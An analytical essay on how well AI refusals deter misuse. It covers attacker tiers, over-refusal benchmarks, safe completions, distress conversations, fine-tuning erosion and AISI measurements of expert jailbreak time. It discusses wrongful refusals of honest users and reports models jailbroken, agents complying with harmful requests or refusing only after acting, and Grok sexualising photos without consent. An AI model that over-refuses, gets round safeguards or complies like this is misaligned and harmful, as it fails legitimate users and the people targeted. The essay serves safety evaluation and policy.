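A bypassed refusal often gives developers no discrete flaw to fix. Anthropic says that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. Its new classifier for Fable 5 also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A patch for a hole in the Windows kernel usually disrupts honest users much less.

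The effect of repairing a bypass also depends on how many others exist. If an attacker tries M candidate prompts in random order and N of them work, the first success comes, on average, at attempt (M + 1)/(N + 1). If the developer repairs k of the working prompts, the search takes (N + 1)/(N − k + 1) times as long on average. Repairing ten bypasses therefore makes the search more than four times as long if there were 12 to begin with, but only about 5% longer if there were 200.

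Barton-Cooper and Gleave's own evidence points towards the larger number. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Their proposal therefore works best if a report lets developers block a whole class of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say some methods can do this from a few examples. Real attackers also copy one another, so fixing a bypass that is already circulating helps more than the formula implies.

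Someone also has to read the reports, and the NCSC and the AI Security Institute warned that sorting them could be expensive. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) describes how a surge of invalid AI-generated reports overwhelmed Google's reviewers, and Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in that programme. Those reports concerned ordinary software, where a reviewer can often run the code to check whether a flaw is real, but someone judging a chemical weapons jailbreak also has to know whether the chemistry is right.

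Coordinated disclosure works least well for open-weight models. The finder is supposed to keep quiet about a bypass until the developer has issued a fix, but an attacker can keep the old weights. A business that runs an open-weight model for its customers might install the corrected version, because it wants the model to refuse reliably. The developer can also use the report to train its next release, but publishing the details will still help anyone who kept the old weights.

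## Who might try to get past a refusal, and with what access?

People who try to get past refusals range from a teenager who rewords a question once to a team that runs its own altered copy of a model. A refusal can stop the teenager without stopping the team, so saying that refusals "work" means little without specifying against whom.

### Six tiers of attacker

The table below sorts users into six tiers by intent, skill and access. The tiers are a makeshift ordering for this discussion, not an established standard, and the times and costs are order-of-magnitude guesses.

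| Tier | Intent | Skill | Access | Time or money | What a refusal would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Ordinary user | No wish to cause harm | None needed | Hosted model | None spent on a bypass | Decline the occasional harmful request without obstructing the rest |
| 1. Casual misuser | Curious, angry or mischievous, but gives up easily | None | Hosted model | A few minutes | Hold against a plain request and a rewording or two |
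| 2. User of published jailbreaks | Wants the answer enough to look for help | Can search and copy | Hosted model | Up to an hour or so | Hold against every bypass in circulation |
| 3. Skilled attacker on a hosted model | Determined | Can invent bypasses and learn from failures | Hosted model, perhaps through many accounts | Hours to months, and perhaps thousands of dollars | Hold against bypasses that nobody has seen before |
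| 4. Fine-tuning customer | Determined, or merely careless | Can prepare training examples | The developer's fine-tuning service | Hours to days, plus fees | Survive further training on examples the customer chose |
| 5. Holder of the weights | Anything from curiosity to sabotage | From almost none to expert | A copy of the weights | A download, a few hundred dollars to alter one, or far more to steal one | Survive any change to the weights, out of the developer's sight |

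Ordinary users aren't attackers, but the table includes them because a change that frustrates attackers can frustrate ordinary users too. A casual misuser might ask for help reading an ex-partner's messages, try a different excuse when the model declines, and then lose interest. Casual misusers are the easiest attackers for refusal training to stop, since they have neither skill nor patience.

A developer can stop people who rely on published jailbreaks by collecting and blocking those jailbreaks, at least until a new one circulates. Skilled attackers find their own, and the developer may learn of them only after the attackers have used them.

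Fine-tuning customers are easy to overlook because most are ordinary businesses. Bengio and colleagues list hosted fine-tuning as one of seven levels of access, between sending requests through an API and downloading the weights. The customer can change the weights, as a downloader can, but the developer still runs the model and can inspect the training examples. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a proposal for regulating who may use which systems, Toh and Jain (2026) point out that a provider can detect such an attack and revoke the resulting model. Customers who mean no harm can also weaken a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on harmless examples.

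People who have the model's weights are the most varied group. They include hobbyists with a downloaded copy, criminal gangs with a stolen copy and dishonest employees of the developer.

Some attackers fit none of the six tiers well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, allows exemptions from classifiers for trusted users. Someone who abused such an exemption would face fewer obstacles than other users of the same hosted model. Someone who hijacks another person's agent by prompt injection is also hard to place, because the target is that person and the attacker may not need to get past a refusal at all.

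### Whom the published schemes have in mind

The published schemes were written for other purposes, and none of them covers all six tiers. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, drew up the most precise scale of attackers for *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how developers could protect their weights from theft. It has five levels of "operational capacity", which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reuse for the theft of research know-how. Each level describes an operation roughly comparable to, or less capable than, the following:

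| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target |
| OC2 | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal tools, but no access |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure without access, or (for the insider) access with far fewer resources |
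| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, including spies | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and the help of a state |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built up over decades |

Even the lowest of RAND's levels assumes some professional expertise and several free days. Ordinary users, casual misusers and most people who copy a published jailbreak have neither, so the levels leave out almost everyone who meets a refusal in daily use. That is reasonable for a study of theft, since few people steal a frontier model on impulse.

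RAND deliberately excludes misuse of a developer's own service. It also excludes models with published weights, because there is no value in guarding individual copies of a public file. RAND's scale therefore measures how hard it is to obtain a closed model's weights. RAND thinks running the model afterwards is easy, and the scale covers little of that step. The thief needs the model's architecture, which he might infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run it, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

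Such thefts seem to be rare so far. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. However, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked and could not be recovered.

Anthropic and OpenAI start with a less skilled attacker, a person with a basic technical background who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate science degree. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, OpenAI considers whether a model gives such a novice meaningful help compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic considers a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, while OpenAI considers a single expert. Anthropic's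 recommendations for the most capable future models also cover users backed by top-tier states and a developer's own staff, including its chief executive.

The two companies account for these people differently. OpenAI sorts models into risk tiers according to whom they could help and how much. A model reaches the middle tier for cyberattacks if it substantially helps small organisations by removing the bottlenecks that keep their operations small. This test doesn't cover how the organisation got the model to cooperate. OpenAI partly addresses that in its older *Preparedness Framework*, which it still maintains, by estimating how likely severe harm is once its safeguards are in place. OpenAI was rewriting that framework in August 2026, so these categories may not last (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

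Anthropic pays more attention to how people get access to the model. At each misuse threshold, it recommends that developers make a strong argument covering both people who use the product and people who steal the weights. For the novice weapon-maker, developers should show that safeguards are hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". This standard allows for an occasional lucky jailbreak. That is sensible for a weapons project, which would probably need many answers over several months, but less sensible for a harm that needs only one answer.

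Anthropic has also said which attackers some of its protections are not meant to stop. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it introduced the ASL-3 measures, which consist of safeguards against universal jailbreaks and security against non-state attackers trying to steal the model's weights. That month, it excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the scope of the security measures. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It says that developers would probably need the fourth of RAND's security levels against better-resourced attackers. That level should thwart most standard operations by leading state hackers.

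Toh and Jain come at the problem from the other side, asking who should be let in. They propose three tiers of AI system:

- Systems for learning would have limited capabilities, and anyone could use them anonymously or download their weights.
- Systems for exploration would serve researchers and businesses, with registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises.
- Frontier systems would be open only to vetted organisations, under recorded and revocable access, and nobody could download them.

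Under Toh and Jain's scheme, a regulator would score each system on its capability, its autonomy, the stakes of its field, and its intended use and safety record, then place it in the highest tier that any of the four scores indicated. The scheme sorts systems and legitimate users, so it takes little account of an attacker's skill. A registered researcher with bad intentions would still get access, though he could be traced afterwards. Toh and Jain accept that weights leak and that some developers will publish them regardless, and they expect the scheme to make uncontrolled copies rarer and more expensive, not to eliminate them.

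All these schemes require stronger protection as the possible harm grows, and according to those that discuss weights, a developer loses most of its control once someone else has a copy. They deal less well with someone who downloads a model that another person has already altered. RAND excludes this case. Anthropic's two routes don't cover it either, since the downloader needn't use the developer's product or steal anything. OpenAI's risk tiers would reflect how much the model helped the downloader, but not where they got it. Toh and Jain do consider this case, as a reason not to publish frontier weights.

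### Why skill and access are separate

RAND puts skill, money, staff and access on a single scale, which it acknowledges is a simplification. By definition, attackers at each level can do everything that those at lower levels can. The six tiers above aren't cumulative. A novice who downloads an altered model is in tier 5, but unlike a tier 3 attacker, he could not invent a jailbreak for a hosted model. He may also be less dangerous than that attacker if the model he downloaded is weak. The tier numbers roughly indicate how much control a person has over the model, not how skilled or dangerous that person is.

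A single scale can hide the difference between access and resources. RAND's third level includes both criminal syndicates, which have skill and equipment but no access, and disgruntled employees, who have access but far fewer resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues group them because robust defences against each require a similar investment, even though the measures only partly overlap. This grouping may be good enough for setting a security budget, but it is less helpful for judging refusals, because an employee who can copy the weights may not be good at writing jailbreaks.

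The separation matters most because skilled people can share what they make. Once an expert has published a copy of a model with the refusals removed, a novice needs only the download and a computer or rented server large enough to run it. Toh and Jain describe how people can repeatedly download, modify and re-upload such copies, with accountability weakening at each step.

RAND points out that estimates of what a state's hacking attack costs often include developing the tools, but a state that already has the tools spends much less on each further attack. Publishing an altered model extends this kind of saving to strangers, who can use the model without repeating the work, whereas a state usually keeps its best tools secret.

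Bengio and colleagues observe that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. This is less reassuring once somebody competent has published a version without them, because other users no longer need the skill. The lack of incentive still protects a good deal, since people who have no interest in a harmful answer won't look for an altered model either.

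Access can also be partial. Bengio and colleagues note that when hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face take a model down, they create a significant barrier for many casual misusers. A determined person can often find a copy elsewhere, but the longer search may deter someone willing to spend only half an hour.

Having one model's weights can help someone attack another model that they can reach only through a website. According to the same review, attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, which are harder to probe because their providers monitor use.

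Finally, getting past a refusal takes different skills from using the answer. A chemist may be able to use the answer but not know how to jailbreak a model, and a hobbyist who collects jailbreaks may not know enough chemistry to use what he gets. More capable models reduce the skill needed to use the answer. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI rated a model's cybersecurity capability as critical for the first time. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anyone who got such a model to cooperate would need much less hacking skill of their own.

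### The cheapest route to an answer

A simple model shows how these routes interact. Let h be the cost of bypassing the hosted model's safeguards, m the cost of obtaining an altered open-weight model that can do the same job, and b the most that a particular person is willing to spend. All three are in hours. The person succeeds if

b ≥ min(h, m),

that is, if his budget covers the cheaper of the two routes.

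Suppose 10,000 people want to misuse a model, with time limits invented for this example. 9,000 ask the hosted model once and give up if it refuses. Another 900 will spend up to an hour, and 90 will spend up to ten hours. The last ten have the skill and equipment to run an altered model of their own, so they succeed whatever happens to the hosted one. At first, nobody else can obtain a good enough altered model within ten hours.

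| Situation | Cheapest route for most people | Who succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bypass takes ten minutes | Ten minutes | 900 + 90 + 10 | 1,000 |
| The developer improves its safeguards, and a bypass takes seven hours | Seven hours | 90 + 10 | 100 |
| A bypass still takes seven hours, but someone publishes an equally capable altered model that takes an hour to obtain | One hour | 900 + 90 + 10 | 1,000 |

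The developer's improvement cuts the number of successes by 90%, but the published model cancels the whole gain, even though the hosted model hasn't changed. Further work on the hosted model's safeguards would then not reduce the number of successes. Even if bypassing them took 70 hours instead of seven, 1,000 people would still succeed, because they would all use the published model, which takes one hour.

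If people can bypass a model's refusals in ten minutes, an altered open-weight model that takes an hour to obtain doesn't help any more of them succeed, because nobody needs it. A developer with weak safeguards therefore can't blame open-weight models for the misuse of its own model. When a developer's safeguards are strong, how much misuse they prevent overall may depend on what other companies release.

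If no open-weight model is capable enough for the job, m is effectively infinite and only h matters. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones, so the hosted route may for a time be the only way to get the newest capabilities. But many jobs don't need them. OpenAI acknowledges in a 2026 plan for cybersecurity that malicious groups can do real harm without the most advanced models, and that capable mid-tier systems already give them a meaningful advantage. The comparison has to be made task by task, because an altered model might be as good as any for writing a phishing email but useless for finding a new flaw in a well-defended network.

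The invented time budgets also take only a few values, which exaggerates some effects and hides others. In the example, raising the bypass time from ten minutes to 50 makes no difference, because everyone in the second group will spend a full hour. Real people give up at different times, so each extra minute would probably make a few more of them stop. Testers have to measure how long it takes to bypass a real model's refusals.

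The example also assumes that the hosted model refuses all 9,000 people who ask once. If it wrongly answered one in 100 of them, another 90 people would succeed. That adds little when 1,000 people already succeed, but it nearly doubles the total when only 100 skilled or persistent people do. A developer that has made bypasses slow can therefore still gain from making plain refusals more reliable.

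### What the model leaves out

People do not always know which route is easiest. Someone might spend an evening arguing with a chatbot without learning that an altered model exists. People who attack a hosted model also risk losing their accounts and perhaps being reported to the police. Some people would accept a slower route to avoid being watched, and others would rather not install anything.

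The difficulty of getting past a refusal also changes as people share bypasses. If one of the 90 persistent attackers published a bypass, the total could return to 1,000 until the developer blocked it. The model describes a single point in time and doesn't include these changes.

Most importantly, it omits the fact that a compliant answer does not in itself cause harm. The answer may be wrong or add nothing to what the person could already do, and the person may have asked out of curiosity or lack the means or nerve to act on it.

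These differences can make the totals misleading. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one in 1,000 of the people with an hour to spend would use the answer to attempt something serious, compared with one in ten of those who spend ten hours or run their own model. The expected number of serious attempts is 10.9 (0.9 + 9 + 1) when a bypass takes ten minutes, and 10 when it takes seven hours. The improved safeguards cut the number of people who get an answer by 90%, but the number of serious attempts by only about 8%, because few of the people they deterred would have attempted anything serious.

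For other harms, the first figure is the better guide. Someone who wants a threatening message to send to a former partner needs no laboratory and little follow-through, because the message itself does the harm. If casual misusers are as likely to send such a message as persistent ones, the same improvement would prevent about 90% of the harm.

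## What do refusals do for people who are not attacking the model?

Refusals work fairly well for people who ask plainly and accept the answer, though much better in some models than in others. They do less for someone in crisis, who needs a good reply more than a correct refusal. They can also weaken without an attack, for instance during a long conversation or after a customer fine-tunes the model with no harmful intent.

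### Plain requests and harmless lookalikes

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published an index on 1 December 2026 that counts wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to the first.

The weighting matters to ordinary users. Suppose a weighted average counted refusals of harmful requests exactly twice as much as answers to harmless ones. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 99% of harmless ones would score 93. A model that refused 99% and answered 81% would get the same score, though it would turn away 19 times as many harmless requests.

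The index combines five tests:

- FORTRESS-AA adapts *FORTRESS* (2025), for which experts wrote adversarial prompts about weapons, terrorism and crime, and paired each with a benign one.
- OR-Bench-AA adapts a test of over-refusal. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* describes its two halves as sensitive but benign prompts, which a model should answer, and toxic ones, which it should refuse.
- CyberSecEval-AA adapts a set of tests, originally from Meta, of whether models will help with cyberattacks.
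- Iris Safety-AA adapts another public safety test.
- AA-Safety-Adversarial, which Artificial Analysis developed itself, checks whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques.

Because at least two of the five use adversarial prompts, a model's score probably understates how well it handles plain requests. The index also starts with harms that almost everyone condemns, such as child abuse or help with weapons, and leaves out areas where the right answer is a matter of judgment or depends heavily on context.

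Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' services and runs open-weight models locally without classifiers. It therefore examines refusals by the model separately from refusals by the API. A hosted model may outscore an open-weight one because of software on the developer's servers rather than better refusal training, though an ordinary user of the hosted model benefits either way.

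Older scores on single tests show how much models can differ. HELM Safety, a leaderboard run by Stanford researchers, includes HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. The original version wraps these in 16 methods of attack, but according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, HELM puts each request directly, much as a casual misuser would. XSTest measures the opposite error too. It mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. These scores, where 1 is perfect, come from HELM's October 2025 release, as collected in Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025):

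| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Grok-4 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

All six models did well on SimpleSafetyTests, which consists of blatantly harmful requests, but their HarmBench scores varied widely. Grok-4 replied unsafely to about 60% of HarmBench's requests, yet averaged 0.84 across HELM's five tests because the others were easier or, like one on social bias, measured something else. The models now score almost alike on XSTest, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* marks as saturated. GPT-5 scored well on both HarmBench and XSTest, so a model can reliably refuse harmful requests without refusing many harmless ones that resemble them.

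Direct requests mostly failed in science as well. In a Chinese test of 38 models on 313 high-risk scientific questions in July 2026, they succeeded 7.6% of the time, 沈 (2026) reports in *《全球大语言模型科技安全防范能力测评报告》发布*.

Models that act for their users have a harder job. In December 2026 Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published a test of 15 open-weight models as agents. It took 735 harmful requests, involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasion of privacy, from 180,000 of real users' conversations with AI. Each model received every request five times in a sandbox cut off from the internet, and another AI system judged whether it had helped. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), the models complied in about 15% of runs on average, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

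A casual misuser gains something by asking again, but less than the average compliance rate would suggest. MiniMax's model complied at least once in five runs for 68.3% of the requests. If each run had independently had a 44.2% chance of compliance, the figure would have been about 95% (1 − 0.558^5), so the model must have refused some requests much more consistently than others.

Arena also found that models went on to comply in 26.9% of runs that began with a tool call, against 2.1% of runs that began with a written reply. In 29.5% of cases the model refused, but only after it had taken some action. A late refusal doesn't undo an earlier action, such as sending an email, whereas a chat model that refuses at the start withholds the whole answer. Arena calls the results a preview and has not yet tested closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini in this way.

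### What wrongful refusals cost

A refusal that stops nobody dangerous still leaves an honest user without the help they asked for. A parent may ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, or a woman may ask how stalkers hide tracking devices because she suspects that her former partner has hidden one. If the model declines, they may search elsewhere, go without the information, or switch to a less careful model. Security professionals face a particular form of this problem because much of their work looks like an attack.

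How cautious should a model be? Let p be the probability that the person asking intends harm, H the harm that a refusal would prevent if so, and B the benefit that an honest person would lose. Refusing does more good than harm if

pH > (1 − p)B, or equivalently p > B/(B + H).

If helping a malicious person does 999 times as much harm as helping anyone else does good, the model should refuse whenever more than one in 1,000 people asking is malicious. If it does only three times as much, the model should answer unless more than a quarter of them are malicious. This is why a developer can reasonably train a model to refuse almost any request for help with a nerve agent but answer most questions about bleach.

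H includes only the harm that the refusal itself prevents. If the same answer is on the first page of a web search, H is close to zero even when the subject is frightening, and the refusal mostly inconveniences honest people. Developers seldom know p or H precisely, however. Wrongful refusals are also easier to overlook than harmful answers, because a harmful answer can make the news, while a student who is refused help with her toxicology homework usually leaves without complaining.

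Test scores don't measure how often models wrongly refuse requests in ordinary use. Researchers choose harmless lookalikes because models tend to refuse them, and most people's requests are nothing like them. A model that wrongly refused 5% of lookalikes might therefore refuse far fewer than 5% of all harmless requests. But it would repeatedly and wrongly refuse people whose work or circumstances involve dangerous subjects, such as nurses, crime novelists and victims of abuse.

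### From refusals to safe completions

The formula assumes that the model must either answer or refuse. With GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI introduced safe completion, a method meant to avoid that choice. The model learns to give the most helpful response it can within safety limits. That may be a full answer, a general one that leaves out dangerous details, or a refusal with an explanation and a safer suggestion.

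OpenAI described the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Older refusal training taught the model to decide from the user's request whether to comply. The new training grades the model's answer instead. In outline, one score s measures how safe the answer is, another score h measures how helpful it is, and the reward is their product, h × s. Take a question that could serve either a fireworks display or a bomb, such as how much energy it takes to ignite a certain mixture. With invented scores, the outcomes might be:

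| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figures and a circuit | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| General safety advice and where to find the manufacturer's limits | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |

Training therefore pushes the model towards the third answer. OpenAI reported that this made GPT-5 more helpful on such ambiguous requests, and that its remaining unsafe answers were less severe than those of an earlier model trained to refuse. A plausible reason is that a model trained either to answer fully or to refuse will answer fully when it mistakes a harmful person for a harmless one, while a model trained to give partial answers reveals less when it makes the same mistake.

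Several partial answers may add up to something dangerous. Partial answers also make refusals harder to count. Replies in the OR-Bench data published by the Stanford AIMS Lab are classified by searching for typical refusal phrases. That works for "I can't help with that", but it may misclassify a reply that declines one detail and supplies the rest.

### People in distress

A flat refusal can be the wrong response to someone who is thinking about suicide. The model should not supply a method, but if it only declines, it may leave the person with nobody to talk to. According to *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to recognise distress, respond with care and guide people towards real-world support.

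Many people need such a reply. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* also reports that about 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These estimates are based on conversations, not diagnoses, so they may include people who were at no immediate risk of suicide and miss people at risk who never mentioned it.

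OpenAI retrained the model with help from more than 170 mental health experts and reported that replies falling short of its desired behaviour became 65% to 80% less common. A relative reduction doesn't show how many such replies remain. A 65% cut would leave 3.5% if the original rate was 10%, but 0.35% if it was 1%.

In a separate test on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, a figure also reported by Çelebi (2025) in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*. The previous version did so 77% of the time, so the share of unwanted replies fell from 23% to 9%. The 9% can't be applied to the 1.2 million people, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for their difficulty. OpenAI also defined what counted as a good reply, and the clinicians who graded replies agreed with one another only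 about three-quarters of the time. The figures are good evidence that the model's replies changed in the direction the experts wanted, but they don't show whether users were safer as a result.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI also began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its reasoning models in September 2025. The company said these models applied safety guidelines more consistently.

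Because such conversations are rare, even a good detector will flag many people who are fine. If 1,500 of a million users showed signs of suicidal planning, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and nearly 10,000 by mistake. Only about one flag in eight would be right. If every flag led to a refusal, the system would refuse to help seven people for each person it was meant to protect, and refusing that person might do harm too. Passing the conversation to a more careful model does little harm to people flagged by mistake, so it is a better use of an unreliable signal.

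### Long conversations

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew longer. In its example, the model might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned suicide, but violate its safeguards after many messages over a long time. The person in the example isn't trying to get around the safeguards. Families have since made similar allegations in lawsuits over deaths.

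The probability of a refusal depends on the text so far. After hundreds of warm and agreeable messages, another agreeable message may be more probable than a sudden change of tone. If safety training examples are mostly short, the model also has less training in breaking such a pattern.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, saw the same decline when it tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with Stanford researchers in November 2025. Adult testers posed as teenagers with mental health problems. The chatbots often replied well to a single explicit message, but did much worse in longer conversations where signs of illness emerged gradually. Because the assessment was qualitative and the conversations were role-played, it is better evidence that replies get worse than of how much worse they get.

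More encouragingly, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its own model, GPT-5, stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations that the company had chosen because they were challenging. OpenAI's later *Update on mental health-related work* announced new methods that simulate extended conversations about mental health to find risks that earlier tests had missed.

Most public safety tests barely measure this problem. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, another widely used safety test, warns that it uses artificial single prompts instead of messages from real vulnerable people, and does not test sustained interactions. HELM's HarmBench scores are also based on single requests, so a model could score 0.98 and still fail someone who has talked to it every night for three months.

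### When the default is missing

Events on the social network X around New Year 2026 show what can happen when a model does not refuse by default. Users could reply to a stranger's photo with a short request, and Grok, the chatbot made by X's sister company xAI, would edit the photo so that the person in it appeared in a bikini or underwear. This required no jailbreak, and Grok often posted the result publicly.

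The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok posted, used an AI tool to identify the sexualised ones, and scaled the results up to the full set. People checked the images that seemed to show children.

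Sampling error hardly affects the larger estimate. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, and with 20,000 images the margin is less than one percentage point either way. The estimate for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance could move it by about a fifth, to between 19,000 and 28,000. The definition of a sexualised image matters more than sampling error. The group counted people in swimwear or underwear as well as more explicit pictures, and could not tell how many of the people shown had agreed. The New York Times counted only sexualised images of women and arrived at a lower number, at least 1.8 million in nine days.

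xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers on 9 January, and on 14 January announced that it would block edits putting real people in revealing clothing. The public flood subsided, but the default was still unreliable elsewhere. Reuters had nine reporters upload clothed photographs of themselves and one another to Grok and ask for sexualised versions, often adding that the subject had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January, and with 29 of 43 in a second round at the end of the month. The drop from 82% to 67% is small enough to be chance, given so few requests. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined the same requests.

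Software for undressing people in photographs already existed, and anyone determined enough could find it. The number of such images still rose dramatically when X let users make them from any photo with one short message. This is good evidence that many people will do harm when it takes little effort, but would not have looked for another tool. A model that refused these requests by default would probably have prevented much of the harm, even though it would not have stopped a skilled attacker.

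The episode is weaker evidence of how much refusals of text achieve. A sexualised image harms its subject as soon as it is public, whereas a recipe for a poison harms nobody until someone makes and uses the poison. The closest parallel in text is the threatening message to a former partner. The images also spread because they appeared in public replies, which showed other users what to ask for. And xAI changed several things within a week, including who could use the feature, while regulators and journalists were watching, so the fall in public images can't show what a refusal alone would have achieved.

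### When a well-meaning customer weakens refusals

A business can also lose part of a model's default behaviour by accident. For example, a law firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts without intending to affect refusals. But if every training example shows the model doing what it was asked, the model becomes more likely to comply with requests in general.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken a model's refusals. They fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a common collection of ordinary instructions and answers, then gave each 330 harmful requests. The share that got a harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small Llama 2 model. Mixing examples of refusals into the training data made the increase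 smaller but did not eliminate it.

Both models are now old, and the exact rates may not carry over to current ones. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser and colleagues, 2025) found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning set-up could noticeably alter the results of a safety test, which is another reason not to rely on any single rate. Two firms could start with the same model and similar contracts and end up with refusals weakened to different degrees.

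A customer who fine-tunes a model therefore can't rely on the developer's published refusal rate, which was measured before the change. The customer has to test the fine-tuned model with harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. A law firm that checks only whether the model writes better contracts could let clients use it without noticing that its refusals had changed too.

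## How much do refusals slow an attacker who only has the hosted model?

Refusals on their own delay a skilled attacker only briefly. Experts now need hours or longer to find a universal jailbreak for the best-defended hosted models, but most of that delay seems to come from classifiers and other protections on the developers' servers. Attackers can still jailbreak some other hosted models with low-effort combinations of public techniques.

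### From ten minutes to seven hours

Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) pose as attackers and try to get forbidden answers out of leading models, often with the developers' cooperation. They reported in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that they had found universal jailbreaks for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

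AISI concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a weapons project would need many answers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's tests, Davies contrasts these jailbreaks with a single toxic output from a model.

AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. On the older one, an expert took 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness, and the attack succeeded on 98% of requests for help with biological misuse. On the newer one, an expert needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and had to invent a complex new attack, which succeeded 89% of the time. Someone who only copies published jailbreaks could have broken the older model but would have had to wait for somebody else to break the newer one.

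Progress was uneven, as three further comparisons by AISI make clear. The times are how long experts took to find a strong universal jailbreak.

| What AISI compared | Less protected | Better protected |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers' recent models, on biological misuse | 30 minutes | More than ten times as long |
| Two kinds of request to the same model | 10 minutes (not biological) | 5 hours (biological) |
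| Two kinds of access | 20 minutes (open-weight) | 5 hours (well-defended closed model) |

AISI attributes these differences mainly to how much work a company puts into its defences, and to which models and subjects it chooses to defend. A monitor built to catch biological misuse does not catch fraud. Subjects with few innocent uses are also easier to defend, because blocking them inconveniences fewer people. Even within one subject, some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

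More capable models are not reliably harder to attack. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with how well they had resisted attacks in a public contest. GPQA scores accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The contest tested agents on many kinds of malicious request, so the figure is weak evidence about biology in particular. But it suggests that developers can't expect safeguards to improve automatically as models become more capable. A more capable model can be easier to attack, for instance if it can respond to requests in a language that its monitor can't process.

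### What expert time measures

Expert time is how long a specialist takes to discover a jailbreak, not to reuse one. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack.

The seven-hour figure also depends on the tester's experience. AISI's testers had practised on leading models for two years, so a capable newcomer might need several times as long. Even so, seven hours is one working day, which would deter almost everyone who is merely curious but not someone who already plans to spend months on a weapon.

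The success rates of 98% and 89% measure compliance. AISI warns that compliance may not indicate risk, because a compliant answer can be wrong or too difficult for a novice to understand.

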